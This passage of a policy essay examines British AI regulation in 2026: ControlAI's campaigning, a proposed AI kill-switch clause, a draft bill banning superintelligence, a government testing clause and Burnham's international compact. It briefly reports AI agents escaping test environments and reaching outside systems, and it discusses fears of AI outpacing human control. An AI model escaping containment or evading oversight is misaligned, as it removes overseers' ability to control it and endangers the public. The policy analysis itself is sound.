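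In Britain, attention to present harms has so far crowded out the frontier bill more than the bill has crowded out attention to present harms. Ministers obtained their power over illegal AI-generated content while the promised bill was still waiting, and the copyright dispute helped delay the bill. But the two do compete. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling in October to agree on which risks its rules should address. A law limited to the most powerful models would do little for someone wrongly rejected by a simple recruitment program.

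ControlAI rejected advice to stick to "current issues". Its case in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* relies on the 112 signatures it had collected by then. A commenter objected that the post offered no other evidence of ControlAI's effectiveness, and counted only 35 MPs among the signatories. The signatures show that politicians will sign a warning about extinction, but not that Parliament should deal with extinction before anything else.

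### The companies' access to ministers

ControlAI does not seem to have answered Weiss-Blatt directly. It usually replies to talk of lobbying by saying that AI companies do far more of it. Miotti told the Epoch Times, in the article that California Insider republished, that the companies were "lobbying hard to slow down public awareness" of the risk of extinction. He has also discussed industry lobbying and comparisons with tobacco regulation on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*.

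One count appears to support him. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ControlAI had about one AI-related meeting with ministers, while industry had at least 530, or more than one per working day. People who work with ControlAI compiled the count, so they had an interest in showing a large gap.

The comparison is not like for like, because ControlAI spends most of its time on peers and backbenchers (MPs who hold no government post), and a count of ministers' meetings misses nearly all of that work. The count also misses industry's meetings with backbenchers. ControlAI says it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office. The count compares a whole industry with one small nonprofit, and a meeting about AI might concern a data centre or a government contract and never touch on frontier safety.

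Despite these faults, the count shows who gets to talk to the people who write government bills. Ministers decide whether to introduce the promised bill, and backbenchers can only press them to do so. ControlAI is in no position to dominate those talks, but the companies' greater access does not excuse an inaccurate line on ControlAI's homepage.

### If the risk is real, and if it is not

Whether ControlAI frightens people is a separate question from whether AI could kill them. A frightening warning should be judged by whether the danger is real. Weiss-Blatt's charge of fearmongering rests largely on the view that the campaigners have no good evidence for the danger.

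Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, defends alarm by arguing that a small group of experts has made wild-sounding predictions about AI for ten years and been right, while those who dismissed the technology as hype have repeatedly been wrong. This track record is good evidence about how fast AI improves but weaker evidence about extinction, because a person can correctly predict that a system will become very capable and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

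Weiss-Blatt counters with a record of failed warnings. Campaigners proposed restrictions on models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and dozens of models have since passed even the highest threshold without disaster. This counts against predictions of catastrophe at those levels. But a threshold can also be a precaution, like a speed limit, and exceeding it without harm doesn't show that it was too low.

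If the risk is real, alarm is reasonable, paid videos are a sensible way to spread it, and the rich donors who fund the campaign are doing something useful. Even then, ControlAI should quote experts accurately and name its funders. Members who signed without understanding the argument would be unreliable allies, since they might withdraw their support as soon as a minister or a company pushed back.

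If the risk is not real, the campaign has used scientists' reputations to spread a false fear, and the harm depends on how Parliament responds. Ng compares the danger to the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. A 20-year pause in AI could do similar harm, including to patients whose treatments arrive too late. The promised bill would do much less harm, and it would still have a purpose, because the AI Security Institute already tests models for other harmful capabilities. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could therefore support compulsory testing and still think a long pause far too harmful.

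## From statement to draft laws, and the Burnham government's response

In 2026 ControlAI's supporters in Parliament began to ask for things the statement had left out. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a short Lords debate by asking whether ministers would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI for its support (official record, reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Five days later Luciana Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that experts disagreed but that some thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

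Unlike the two peers, Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel (Leeds Central and Headingley) put two legal texts before Parliament, both with ControlAI's help. He first proposed an emergency power to switch AI systems off, and then a ban on building superintelligence.

### The kill switch amendment

In the spring Sobel proposed a new clause, NC12, for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one.

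A minister could use the powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". The clause defines that as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Data centres would have to rehearse a shutdown and install the equipment needed to obey an order.

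Eleven MPs added their names: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government did not endorse the clause.

In a post on X that the magazine quoted, Miotti argued that the power would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain. The clause hardly supports him, because the emergency has to involve both a network that is already compromised and an AI system that is already available to essential services or to many people in the UK. A company training a dangerous model in private would meet neither condition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also presents the clause as a possible first legal definition of superintelligence, but the word appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would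 have to cover in six-monthly reports.

MPs debated NC12 alongside many other amendments on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It had not got into the bill by July, since Sobel was then urging the House of Lords to take it up. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, did so and called such powers a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

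### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel announced his second proposal in July in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He wrote that OpenAI's systems had recently escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and that a kill switch would not be enough against systems more capable than the engineers trying to contain them. He said he would therefore table a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence in Britain and seek a global ban. Ahmed described Berger that month as "leading the charge" for ControlAI's campaign, but she was not the bill's sponsor.

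Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September (UK Parliament, 2026) under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. He told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm said such bills very rarely become law because they lack time and government support.

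ControlAI drafted the bill and, in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write it. The provisions described here come from ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from the version printed for Parliament.

The draft defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state and does not mention a system's intelligence. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A specialised hacking system might therefore count, while a system that outperformed every human scientist would count only if it could also defeat those authorities. This definition is more precise than "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", the wording in ControlAI's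 plan, but nobody could safely test whether a system met it, because that would mean testing whether the system could overpower the state.

ControlAI deals with this by restricting what comes before superintelligence, in three ways:

- Large suppliers of computing power for AI would have to record who uses it and for what purpose.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The skills count only when a system can exercise them without meaningful human direction.
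- Automated AI research would be a crime in itself, where an AI system shapes the direction or methods of the work and no person has approved them before each main stage.

It would be an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. For the reckless offence, a court would presume a substantial risk whenever a developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had not given the risk proper consideration, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code would be a defence to the intentional offence.

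These provisions would affect ordinary frontier development long before anyone built a superintelligence. The day before Sobel's speech, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling about every five months. A company that trained the next such model in Britain would probably improve a precursor skill, and would then depend on a court accepting that it had been careful enough. The bill therefore comes closer to freezing some of frontier models' main abilities than its title suggests.

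Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally order the destruction of the model. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. The Home Secretary would enforce the law and could delegate this to a public body, but the draft does not name the AI Security Institute. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could also halt work for up to six months at a time if a model's skills were approaching a dangerous level, even if nobody had broken the law.

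The draft's section on fines for ignoring the precautions mistakenly cites a subsection on the Home Secretary's duty to review them. The draft covers only activities with a substantial part in the UK, a limit that is clearly intentional. It could apply to a London laboratory using computers abroad, but not to a company working entirely in California. Because of this limit, the draft would also require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year.

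Parliament listed the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. The debate probably did not take place, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described a debate planned for 19 November as the first of its kind. Most private members' bills get no debate on such Fridays because the bills ahead of them use up the time.

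### "Not the right approach"

On 11 September, three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers, among them the Conservative Zac Goldsmith, as well as the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. Unlike the earlier statement, this letter committed them to a ban.

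The government said the bill was not the right approach. It had already told journalists that it would not back a ban but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Narayan's statement of 7 September helps explain this position. He described AI agents that had broken out of test environments and reached outside systems, including in an incident at the AI Security Institute itself. He treated these incidents mainly as containment failures to be remedied with better security, and believed that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

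At Labour's conference in the autumn he went further and claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. His two reasons, Breese reported, were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind. He said he would not do "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers of the law firm CMS, whom Breese quoted, said Narayan was "overstating the position". Training on other people's work without a licence can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the owner would usually bring a civil claim. A developer that bought licences or used its own material could train lawfully. Copyright also offers little protection against a model trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it accepted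 there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

Narayan's point about infrastructure is true for now, but Labour came to power promising to clear planning barriers to data centres. If it succeeds, it will weaken one of the two obstacles he was relying on. Neither obstacle affects whether a model is safe. Narayan took a different tone on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), speaking of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

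### The October amendment to the cyber bill

Later that month the government proposed its own new clause for the cyber bill that Sobel had tried to amend. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described wide powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run tests themselves, with sanctions for those that refused. These powers look much like the compulsory testing that Labour had promised, but their starting point is different.

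The clause would cover developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier". This would apply wherever the developer was based, so the clause could cover American and Chinese companies. It could also cover the maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

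The clause would presumably not cover a developer if no essential service depended on its models. That could leave out a powerful new system that a company was still training or using only for its own research, which is where Sobel and ControlAI expect the worst danger to arise. The manifesto would have covered companies whose models were among the most powerful, whoever used them. The government's clause also concerns inspection and testing, whereas NC12 was a power to shut systems down.

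Smith objected to how ministers had introduced the clause. They tabled it at the last main stage for amendments, so a Lords sitting on Monday 26 October was probably the only real chance to examine it. Because the bill had started in the Commons, MPs would still have to approve any Lords changes, but they usually get little time to do so. This was a poor procedure for a power over foreign companies that Parliament had been waiting two years to discuss.

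Her other objection was that the clause would add friction. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and relies on foreign models, including for finding and fixing security flaws. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK's rate was more than half the EU's even though it had nothing like the EU's AI Act, so a testing law cannot be the main cause of the delays. The gap of four percentage points is a rough guide to what stricter European rules might add, though other EU laws may account for part of it.

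The bill had still not passed on 30 November. That day the government promised to pass it and said it would table another amendment, on a review of whether the rules should cover government services.

### Pressure from committees and backbenchers

In September, Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI law. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reported the cross-party demand for tighter rules alongside warnings from industry whistleblowers. On 18 November, the Commons business committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The October clause would fill part of that gap if it became law.

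Lake's debate was due the next day. He had supported NC12, and before the debate he argued that Parliament owed it to future generations "to act while we still can". The committees and Lake were asking for regulation, which many opponents of Sobel's ban could support, but no frontier AI bill followed.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham had been planning an international agreement since September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham wanted Britain to act as an honest broker. On 30 November, he set out the agreement's content before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees.

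He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, but was still "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

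Burnham also discussed present attacks, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and he linked the trend to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP whose committee had written *Guardrails for growth*, asked whether the companies would accept his principles. Burnham replied that people in the industry had themselves told him intervention was needed.

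Burnham's plan is a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

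Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing. The announcement commits the government to passing the cyber bill but not to introducing the promised frontier bill. Two days later, in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) also expected 2027 to be the important year for regulation.

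The second and third guardrails largely match the short bill that Peter Kyle described in 2024. Burnham has therefore accepted most of what Labour promised, but he is seeking it from other governments first.

### Whether Britain should wait for other countries

The best argument for waiting is that a dangerous system built abroad would threaten Britain as much as one built at home. Sobel's bill could not stop a company in California, and it could push researchers to leave the UK without making anyone safer. A ban might also make it harder for Burnham to act as an impartial mediator, if Washington saw it as an attack on American companies. International standards could spare developers a different test in every country. Sobel conceded in July that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own.

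Lord Browne, the former defence secretary who advises ControlAI, argued for the opposite order in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence first and then recruit other states, relying on their shared interest in preventing it. That interest may be weaker than he thinks, because a government that expects to control superintelligence, or fears that a rival will get it first, has a reason to keep pursuing it.

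Waiting is also riskier the faster AI improves. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Burnham cannot make either sign. If they refuse, or agree only to general principles, Britain will have relied on companies' goodwill for another year, while its own institute thinks control could fall behind. It will also have asked other countries to accept independent checks that it does not fully require at home.

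The case for waiting for international agreement is much stronger for a ban, which achieves little unless other countries join it, than for compulsory testing. Even without a G20 agreement, Britain could learn what a foreign company's model can do before British hospitals and power stations depend on it. Ministers evidently partly accept this, since their October clause would apply to foreign developers without waiting for a treaty. They could extend the same duty to all the most powerful models and update the tests once international standards exist.
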